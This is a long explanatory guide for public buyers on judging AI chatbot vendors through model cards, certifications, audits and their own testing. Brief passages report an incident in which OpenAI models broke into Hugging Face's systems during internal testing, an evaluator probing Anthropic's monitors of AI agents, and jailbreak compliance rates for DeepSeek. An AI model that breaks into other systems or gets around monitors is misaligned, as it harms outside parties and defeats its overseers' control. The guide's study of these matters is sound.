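*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models in several set-ups, including one that splits a task into parts, has the model handle each part separately and combines the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, this set-up lowered the rate of safe answers by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A drop of 38 points could make a good model unusable. Model cards do not currently give a separate safety rate for each way of deploying the model, and the paper proposes that they should.

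The buyer also needs to know which safeguards were on during each test. Developers sometimes switch them off to measure what a model can do, and those results make the finished product look more dangerous than it is. A buyer can also make the opposite mistake and credit a product with safeguards it lacks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing. The card covers red teaming by several outside organizations, tests for sycophancy, and system-level protections. A city whose vendor uses GPT-5 through the API should ask which of those system-level protections apply to its chatbot.

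Many cards leave out safety-critical information. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined a sample of 100 and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Omissions are the hardest thing to notice in a card. A buyer can list its users' languages and ages, along with conditions of use such as phone calls and long conversations, and search the card for each. Language deserves particular attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. A Slovenian city could not learn about such a drop from a card with results only in English.

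### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models of May 2025. Twelve had published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen and badly on new ones.

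The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the size of the fall means little because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Stanford HAI presents the fall as evidence that AI companies became less transparent, and this has some support, since some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. IBM scored 95, which suggests that when other companies don't disclose information, it is mostly by choice, and Wan and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

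*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products, rather than their developers, as of the end of 2025. All are AI agents, which can hold a conversation and also take actions such as updating a customer's record. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about external testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card about the agent itself.

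Workplace products were the least documented. The researchers found no information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies set up their own agents, is typical. HubSpot lists its compliance certificates and names an outside firm that tested its security, but doesn't disclose the test's method or results. Customers have to configure many of the safeguards themselves, so a general test of the platform would not cover every agent they build.

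The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure for such products "dangerously lagging". The index it reports on supports that claim about public information, but cannot show that companies never ran the tests, because the researchers read only public material and just four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. A buyer should ask for unpublished results before assuming that none exist.

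### Asking a second time

Kuehnert and colleagues want governments to keep using the FactSheet, but argue that it works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for judging quality. Even a poor answer, they say, can give a buyer something to ask about. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who the reviewers are, what they look at and how often they overrule the software. A privacy specialist at one city said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city and knew the request wasn't a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the sheets alone, and suggest that governments combine them with audits, pilots and tests.

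The evidence for dialogue comes mostly from interviews, and the researchers did not follow purchases to see whether later answers were better. The transparency index offers some independent support. After Wan and colleagues sent developers their draft scores, the developers clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Those developers faced a public ranking, but the prospect of winning a contract should also motivate vendors to respond.

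One vendor in the FactSheet study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the product is a chatbot for a city's residents. The city could write back with these questions:

- Which version did you test, on what date, and with which model, system prompt, documents and filter settings? The city can compare the answer with the version in its trial account.
- What questions did you use, and who wrote them? With the file in hand, the city can see whether they resemble what its residents ask.
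- What counted as accurate? The rule should cover answers that are partly right and refusals to answer, and the city can apply it to a few answers to see whether it reaches the same grades.
- How many answers were right, wrong or refused, in each language and on each subject?
- Who graded the answers? If a language model did, which one, and how often did a person check its grades?
- May we have the transcripts and put some of the questions to the product ourselves?

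Suppose the vendor replies that it asked 300 questions in English and 100 in Spanish, and that the chatbot answered 285 of the English ones and 75 of the Spanish ones correctly. That makes 360 out of 400, so the 90% is true, but the chatbot was right 95% of the time in English and only 75% in Spanish. Suppose also that it refused to answer 25 of the remaining 40 questions and gave false information on the other 15. The city would want to read those 15 answers first, to see how serious the errors were.

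The city could then pick 20 questions at random from the vendor's file and put them to the chatbot again. A few answers may change by chance, but several new errors would suggest the product or its settings had changed since the test, or that the vendor had graded generously. If the vendor cannot produce either the questions or the transcripts, the city should treat the 90% figure as unsupported and leave it out when comparing products.

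## What security and management certificates establish

A certificate should be better evidence than a questionnaire answer because someone outside the company has checked something. Conversational AI vendors most often present a SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which cover information security, or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how an organization manages AI. None of these shows how often a chatbot gives wrong or dangerous answers. The newer AIUC-1 scheme includes tests of the product, but its certificate doesn't give a failure rate either.

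### How certification works

Certification starts with a standard, a written set of requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many of the best-known standards but does not certify anyone itself. A vendor hires a certification body, whose auditors compare the vendor's practices with the standard. The audit has a defined scope, which may be the whole company, one office or one product line. A vendor that passes gets a certificate listing the standard, the scope and the dates. Certificates for ISO management standards normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

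Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. IAS (2026), one such body in the US, states on one certifier's accreditation certificate that it reviews the certifier's management, assesses its procedures on site and watches its auditors work with clients. The accreditation covers only the kinds of certification listed on the certificate. A certifier may be accredited for information security but not for AI management, so a buyer should check the list. IAS also warns that accreditation does not imply endorsement of the "design or performance characteristics" of the products a certifier approves.

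### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

SOC 2 is a report, though vendors often call it a certification. Its criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes them as the framework that licensed independent accountants use to assess an organization's controls over its information systems. A control is a rule or mechanism for preventing a problem, such as a requirement that a manager approve every software change.

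BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* lists the five areas a SOC 2 report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report assesses the controls at a single point in time, while a Type 2 report assesses how well they worked over a period, typically several months.

To test whether the vendorem removes access when employees leave, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the audit period and check when each lost access to the vendor's systems. If two of them still had access weeks later, the auditor would record an exception, and the vendor could add a response. The auditor might still give a favorable opinion overall, so a buyer who reads only the first page could miss the exception.

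The buyer receives the full SOC 2 report, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. It contains the auditor's opinion, the vendor's description of its system, and the controls the auditor tested, with the results. The description is worth reading carefully because a vendor may leave its suppliers' controls out of the audit. A chatbot vendor's suppliers may include the developer of the language model, whose servers receive every conversation. The buyer would then also need the developer's SOC 2 report.

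A SOC 2 report does not give a failure rate for a chatbot's answers because the auditor samples records of controls and does not grade answers. The SOC 2 category closest to answer accuracy is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but a chatbot can process every message as designed and still give a tenant the wrong appeal deadline.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 trust services criteria, and the public can comment until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed changes to how vendors describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Whichever criteria apply, a SOC 2 report is useful only if the buyer collects it, and Ontario approved some vendors of AI note-takers without such reports.

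An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines how an organization manages information security, including how it identifies risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems. The buyer usually receives only a certificate of a page or two, with far less detail than a SOC 2 report. The buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and explains why it left others out. The auditor may never have used the chatbot, so the buyer can't get a failure rate from the certificate.

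Both documents still help buyers judge how well a vendor protects users' conversations. Residents may tell a city's chatbot about their debts, health or immigration status, and the city can't easily inspect the vendor's servers.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organization develops, provides or uses AI. According to ISO (2023), the standard is a way to manage AI risks across an organization "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

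Suppose a vendor's policy requires a test for harmful advice before each release, and a manager has to approve the result. The auditor might ask for the test records and approvals from several releases. The vendor could still meet the standard if it had decided to tolerate harmful advice in 5% of test conversations, recorded its reasons and followed its own procedure. A city might find 5% far too high, but the certificate would not show the figure. The city could ask for the test records, and a certified vendor would find it hard to claim it has none.

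Buyers also need to check that the certificate's scope includes developing or providing the product they want. ISO designed the standard for organizations that use AI as well as those that sell it, so a company could in principle obtain a certificate for its internal use of AI while selling a chatbot that the certificate doesn't cover.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs who may audit these systems. According to ISO (2025), it adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess certification bodies. NABCB, India's accreditation body, has already built the requirements into the checklist in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

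ISO's final draft of 42006 required the audit team to have the skills for the client's type of AI, such as language processing, and for its use, such as healthcare, though no single auditor needed all of them. The draft also barred certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. Otherwise, auditors who helped design a system would be judging their own work.

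ISO published 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It published 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify against 42001, in July 2025. Certifiers therefore issued the first certificates before those requirements existed, and some of those certificates may still be valid. A buyer can ask whether the certifier has since met the 42006 requirements.

A vendor may also have a separate certificate for its product. ISO notes in the introduction to 42006 that a 42001 certification can form part of a product certification scheme. The buyer would then need to find out what that scheme required of the product, since the 42001 audit would be only one part of it.

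### Schemes that go further

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, such as a customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds, and it includes tests of the product itself. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly with $15 million in venture funding (Fortune, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability.

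According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the vendor fix any gaps in its policies and technology, then tests the working system for problems such as hallucinations, leaked data and harmful outputs. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. Schellman was the first firm to do these audits, and BSI, the British standards body, now audits vendors' operational controls under the scheme. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review the product's code, configuration and logs, which a vendor would rarely show to a customer.

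AIUC-1 also requires more frequent testing than the older schemes. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the certified chatbot vendor Fin, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor needs new technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. The standard's text, as copied in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires quarterly outside tests for hallucinations in products that generate text or speech.

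The AIUC-1 tests could produce a failure rate, but a certificate only shows that the product passed. Many of the tests simulate attacks, and a chatbot that resists an attempt to extract its instructions may still misread an ordinary question about housing benefit. AIUC-1 is still better evidence about behavior than ISO/IEC 42001, and a buyer that can get the detailed results should find them useful.

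AIUC's business model is harder to defend because the company wrote the standard, authorizes the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This argument is reasonable for harms that lead to insurance claims, but weaker when a resident misses a deadline because of bad advice and never finds out that the chatbot was wrong.

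AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 would have barred a certifier from doing this for an ISO/IEC 42001 client. Schellman acts only as an assessor in the scheme, which provides some separation, but AIUC still runs the tests.

The scheme gained a more established partner in October 2026, when the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A buyer offered the combined certification should still read the two parts separately, since a clean security report provides little evidence about the AI system's answers.

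Companies with AIUC-1 certificates include Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the software tools Cursor and Lovable. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI for auditors, announced its certification in May, and the finance software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Each company said it was the first in its field, so a buyer may find that none of the vendors it is considering has a certificate yet, which alone would be a poor reason to reject them.

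HITRUST, a US organization best known for security certification in healthcare, also certifies AI systems. The vendor hires outside assessors to check the controls that protect a deployed system from threats such as data theft and manipulated inputs. HITRUST then reviews their work and issues the certificate, which lasts one or two years depending on the broader security assessment it accompanies. The process is much closer to a security audit than to a test of the system's answers. A hospital could use the certificate to judge whether a chatbot protects patients' data, but would need other evidence that the chatbot recognizes the symptoms of a heart attack.

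### How much weight to give a certificate

The best argument for certificates is that they save buyers money. One audit can serve hundreds of customers, while a small city could not afford to send its own accountants to every vendor or hire someone to read the code. Certificates also set a minimum standard. A vendor with no process for removing former employees' access should have trouble getting through a SOC 2 audit without the auditor reporting an exception, which the buyer can ask about.

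A certificate also gives the buyer a named outside party to hold to account. The Journal of Accountancy argues that accountants are well placed to evaluate AI systems because a strict licensing regime enforces their independence. Certification bodies for 42001 need procedures for handling complaints and for suspending or withdrawing certificates, so a buyer that catches a vendor breaking its own rules has somewhere to report it. However, the draft of 42006 required certifiers to have insurance or similar cover but noted that this "is not product liability", so a family harmed by a chatbot's advice should not expect the certifier's insurance to pay.

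The main weakness of these certificates is that the vendor largely chooses what the auditor examines. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so vendors decide which agent to certify and which of its tools and data to include. He also warns that vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. A school or a crisis service would care most about those areas.

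The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, who has an interest in being hired again. In Fieldguide's announcement, Schellman's chief executive praised Fieldguide's product testing as some of the most rigorous her firm had seen. A buyer should not treat this praise as an independent assessment, though it doesn't show that the audit was lax. Schellman was also the first certifier that ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Two certificates held by one vendor may therefore come from the same audit firm, so the buyer should check who issued them before counting them as independent evidence.

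Certificates also go out of date. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended, and vendors often cover the time since then with a self-attested letter stating that nothing important has changed. Security controls may change slowly enough for this to be tolerable, but a vendor can replace a chatbot's language model overnight.

### Reading a real certification announcement

Buyers often first hear of a certificate through a press release. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced on August 27, 2026, that its aIQ Capture platform had earned AIUC-1 certification (KPMG, 2026). The announcement is more specific than most advertising, but a company considering the platform would need to ask for more information.

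| What to check | What KPMG announced | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Product | aIQ Capture, an AI platform that KPMG developed | Confirmation that the buyer will receive this product |
| Scope | Security, reliability and governance controls | The tools, data and languages in the audit |
| Version | Not given | The model, instructions and settings at the last test |
| Tests | More than 900, on subjects including hallucinations and content safety | The number of tests and failures for each subject |
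| Exceptions | Not given | Any controls or tests that failed, and the fixes |
| Expiry | Not given | The certificate's dates and the latest quarterly results |

A press release would not normally include all of this, and KPMG may provide it to customers who ask. If the certificate follows the usual 12-month term, it should expire by late August 2027. The first quarterly retest was due by late November 2026, so a company buying in December could ask for the results.

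A buyer can't tell how well the platform did in the 900 tests without knowing how many it failed. The tests also cover several subjects, so the number on any one of them may be much smaller. A buyer that cares about hallucinations needs to know how many of the tests covered them, and whether the testers used documents like its own.

KPMG and AIUC both had commercial reasons to present the result favorably, because KPMG was joining the group of companies that helps shape the standard and AIUC's co-founder described the certification as "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". The announcement calls the validation independent but doesn't name the audit firm that did the work, so buyers should ask which firm it was.

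Suppose the company wants to use the platform to answer employees' questions about parental leave. KPMG's announcement supports the claim that aIQ Capture went through outside testing and met the AIUC-1 standard. It does not support a claim that the platform will answer correctly from this company's leave policy, answer equally well in Spanish, or respond safely to an employee who mentions suicide, and it doesn't cover KPMG's other AI products. The ISO 42001 certification mentioned in the same announcement concerns how KPMG manages AI and would not fill any of these gaps.

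## Independent testing and auditing of AI behavior

An outside evaluator can report details that a certificate usually omits, such as how many answers were wrong and the text of the worst ones. But evaluators described as "independent" work under very different arrangements. A consumer group may test a chatbot from an ordinary account without asking permission. An auditor may work inside a company for weeks, paid by that company under a contract that lets it cut parts of the report. A buyer needs to know what the evaluator could see, who chose the tests, who paid and who controlled publication.

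### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with an ordinary account sees what a user sees. Common Sense Media tested Google's search features this way, so its results covered the model, instructions, filters and interface working together. But outsiders can count failures only in their own conversations, so they can't tell how often real users run into the same problem. They also can't tell whether the vendor changed the product during the test. Many business products have no public version, so the evaluator needs an account from the vendor or a customer.

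Most outside evaluations of leading models have used the API, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Through the API, an evaluator can put thousands of questions to a known version of the model. Developers sometimes also supply a version without its usual safeguards, so evaluators can see what the model could do if those safeguards failed. These tests don't cover what a vendor adds to the model.

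Public documents show what a company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and seven developers scored zero on internal audit. The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, so a low score may reflect a vague policy rather than careless practice.

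Internal records, such as logs of real conversations, incident reports and unpublished test results, can show what the company actually did. If a vendor ran its safety test six times and advertised the best result, an evaluator with the records could find the other five. An evaluator who sees only the company's own report has much less to go on. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

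A vendor that chooses the test questions can avoid its product's weak points, and one that sees the questions in advance can fix the product's answers to just those questions. A buyer should prefer a test in which the evaluator wrote the questions and the vendor saw them only afterward.

### A scale for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper covers frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best available.

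| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has the reported properties, if that information is right | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and examines the company more broadly | The findings depend less on the company's word and cover more than one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
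| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | The findings hold for the company as a whole, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to detect serious deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the product. An AAL-2 audit could provide good evidence that a vendor's safeguards are poor, so a vendor that advertised only the level would be hiding the result.

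The proposal would also create work for some of the paper's contributors. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Their stake is a reason to scrutinize the recommendation that governments require audits when they buy AI, although buyers would benefit from such a rule too.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. This advice is useful even for a small purchase. A chatbot's auditor might state that the results apply only while the product uses a named model, a numbered version of its instructions and the same filter settings. If the vendor then switched models, the buyer would know to treat the audit as out of date.

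Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that developers are ready for audits. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for audits of catastrophic risk, but much less of one for a chatbot that answers questions about housing appeals, because the city knows the correct deadline and can count how often the chatbot gets it wrong.

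### Evaluators inside the developers

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually at the developer's offices. They can use internal systems, read documents and question staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.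 Working on site therefore doesn't guarantee that an evaluator sees everything relevant.

The paper recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redactions affected the conclusions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. The company argues that it can't make all its safety information public, because some could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could not veto the six-member team's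 findings. It could require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decided what fell into those categories.

That was an improvement on the terms for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to veto. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions, but if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would probably never have heard of it.

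Redaction mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one EconoTimes described. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what it showed.

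METR was able to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. METR, for example, sets its own priorities, but the first phase covers only one large training run. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm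 something, Apollo may say so.

These assessments mostly concern how developers train and use powerful models internally. They don't test whether a city's chatbot gives the right advice about benefits. A buyer can still ask a vendor for similar terms, such as letting an evaluator disclose every redaction and every refusal to provide information.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements, such as publishing its approach to catastrophic risks.

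### Published tests that cost the buyer nothing

A buyer can also use test results that someone else has already paid for. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a model prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and specialized advice such as medical or legal guidance. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts, half of which MLCommons kept secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Automated graders check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

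The grades run from Poor to Excellent. A model earns Excellent if it gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The other grades depend on how its failure rate compares with that of reference models. In the first published results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received Very Good and GPT-4o received Good. Those models are now old, so buyers should look for results on the exact model in the product they are considering.

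AILuminate's first version mainly tested models, using single messages rather than long conversations. It also didn't penalize over-refusal. A good grade, like a good system card, is evidence about the model, not the finished product. If the grade is poor, the buyer has good reason to ask what the vendor has added to make the product safer.

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist firms to test finished products. The report on this Global AI Assurance Pilot, published that May, shared lessons about testing and did not rank the products. One lesson was that teams should not expect ready-made test questions to suit their application, so a hospital and a bank would each need to write some of their own. The foundation also offers Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that a buyer's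 technical staff can use to run tests.

Government evaluators have mostly tested models rather than the products vendors build on them. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI companies, and both DeepSeek and the American developers have since released newer models, but the gap is too large to ignore. A vendor's own filters might make a product built on a DeepSeek model much safer than the 94% figure suggests, but the vendor should have to demonstrate this.

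### Small vendors and shared tests

Most of this work covers a few large developers, but many buyers deal with small vendors. They would learn little about a small company's chatbot from even an excellent audit of Anthropic or OpenAI. Such an audit can help a buyer avoid a developer with weak security or careless testing, but it doesn't cover what the vendor adds to the developer's model. The vendor and each of its customers may be too small to pay for an audit of the vendor itself.

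Buyers could share the cost of testing. If testing one product costs $60,000 and 20 cities want to buy that product, each would pay $3,000 and could read the full results. The evaluator could send every city's version the same core test messages, such as one from a suicidal resident or a request in Spanish. Each city would add questions about its own rules, because a correct answer about parking in one city may be wrong in another.

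Sharing would also make the evaluator answerable to the cities, which would choose the evaluator, approve the scope and control publication. An evaluator who wanted more work would have to satisfy them rather than the vendor. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument in its own case. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says evaluators should be funded by pooled or government money instead of direct payments from developers. The proposal concerns evaluations of developers, but the same conflict of interest arises when a vendor pays for a test of its chatbot.

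Cities that pool their testing face some practical problems. If the group publishes both its questions and its results, other cities can use the results without paying, and the vendor can correct the chatbot's answers to those questions without fixing the rest of the product. The group could publish the results and keep the questions secret, but public records laws might force a city to release the questions. Local settings are a harder problem, because the shared failure rate no longer applies to a city's chatbot if that city switches off a filter the others use.

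Pooled testing works best when many similar buyers use a product in much the same way. The GovAI Coalition, which already shares vendors' fact sheets among US governments, would be a natural organizer. Pooling would help much less with a chatbot built for a single hospital. The hospital would have to pay for an outside test or run its own.

### Checking the evaluator

A buyer should first find out who pays the evaluator and what else connects it to the vendor. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture appears to conflict with that standard. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc.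 Accenture might still evaluate Anthropic honestly, but it has a lot to lose if the relationship goes badly.

METR limits its financial ties to AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It discloses that it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies. A small testing firm may not be able to avoid taking vendors' money, but it can disclose what share of its income comes from the vendor and whether payment depends on the result.

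An evaluator's past reports are better evidence of its independence than its policies. A buyer can look for published findings that a client would not have liked, and for a clear account of any changes the client requested. When METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier Anthropic report, it published both versions and explained the differences. The evaluator should also say how any redactions affected its conclusions, because some matter much more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents used inside four large developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report says so.

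Whether an evaluator is competent depends on the product. A firm skilled at breaking through filters may know nothing about housing law, and would mark a confident but wrong answer as safe. For a tenancy chatbot, the evaluation team needs someone who knows the local rules and someone who speaks each language in the test. A city could give the evaluator ten transcripts that its own housing staff have already graded. If the grades differ, the evaluator should be able to explain why. The city can also ask for a complete earlier report and check whether it includes the questions, the grading rules and the number of failures.

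The evaluator will probably handle confidential transcripts, so its security matters too. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A buyer should ask any evaluator about such incidents and be wary if it refuses to answer.

The buyer should ask to see the publication terms in the evaluator's contract. These terms should specify whether the vendor could block the report, what it could redact, and whether the evaluator could disclose the redactions. If neither company will share those terms, the buyer should assume that the vendor could have removed the worst results.

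## How a buyer can test a system before purchase

A buyer can also have its own staff test a product. The staff first write rules for what counts as a failure. They then hold a planned set of conversations with the product the vendor intends to deliver and count the failures. Much of the practical guidance comes from Singapore, where a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. The kit is written mainly for developers and outside testers, but a buyer can follow most of its steps.

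### Preparing the test

The buyer first needs an account on the configuration it would receive, with the same model version, system prompt, filters and documents. The vendor should list these settings and agree not to change them during the test. IMDA recommends testing once every component is in place and treating the product as a black box, which means judging it only by its inputs and outputs. This suits buyers, who can rarely see how the product works internally. A vendor may not want to load a city's web pages before it has a contract, but the city can reduce the work by supplying only a few hundred pages on the subjects it cares about most.

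Next, the buyer lists the harms that matter for its own users. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, settled on three groups: undesirable content such as hate speech, unqualified legal, financial or medical advice, and political content that could make the civil service look partisan. GovTech drops tests that don't fit a product, so it would skip the medical advice tests for a chatbot that teaches biology. The paper recommends consulting legal, technical and compliance staff. A city should also consult its service counter staff, because they know what residents misunderstand.

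The list also has to define a good answer for each harm. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to decline any conversation about self-harm, so even a kind and safe reply would count as a failure. That rule would be bad for a city, since a resident facing eviction may well mention suicide. The city would want the chatbot to give a crisis line and offer a person to talk to.

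The buyer should set its limits before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favorite. IMDA advises recording the reason for any later change. Where no obvious limit exists, the guide suggests comparing the product with the people who do the job now. A city could put 50 of its test questions to its own call center, which would give it a baseline for judging a vendor's accuracy figure. Many officials lack one.

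### Writing the conversations

Most of the test prompts should be ordinary questions, preferably from help desk records with personal details removed. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. Those numbers are enough to cover a topic, but measuring a low failure rate can take many more prompts.

Finding realistic questions is often the hardest part of testing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says that 13 of the 17 organizations in Singapore's testing pilot had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. One tester had a language model write questions from the document that a road safety chatbot searched. This is quick, but the questions may borrow the document's wording and so be easier to answer than residents' own questions. For example, someone who has just received an eviction notice may not know the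 word "appeal".

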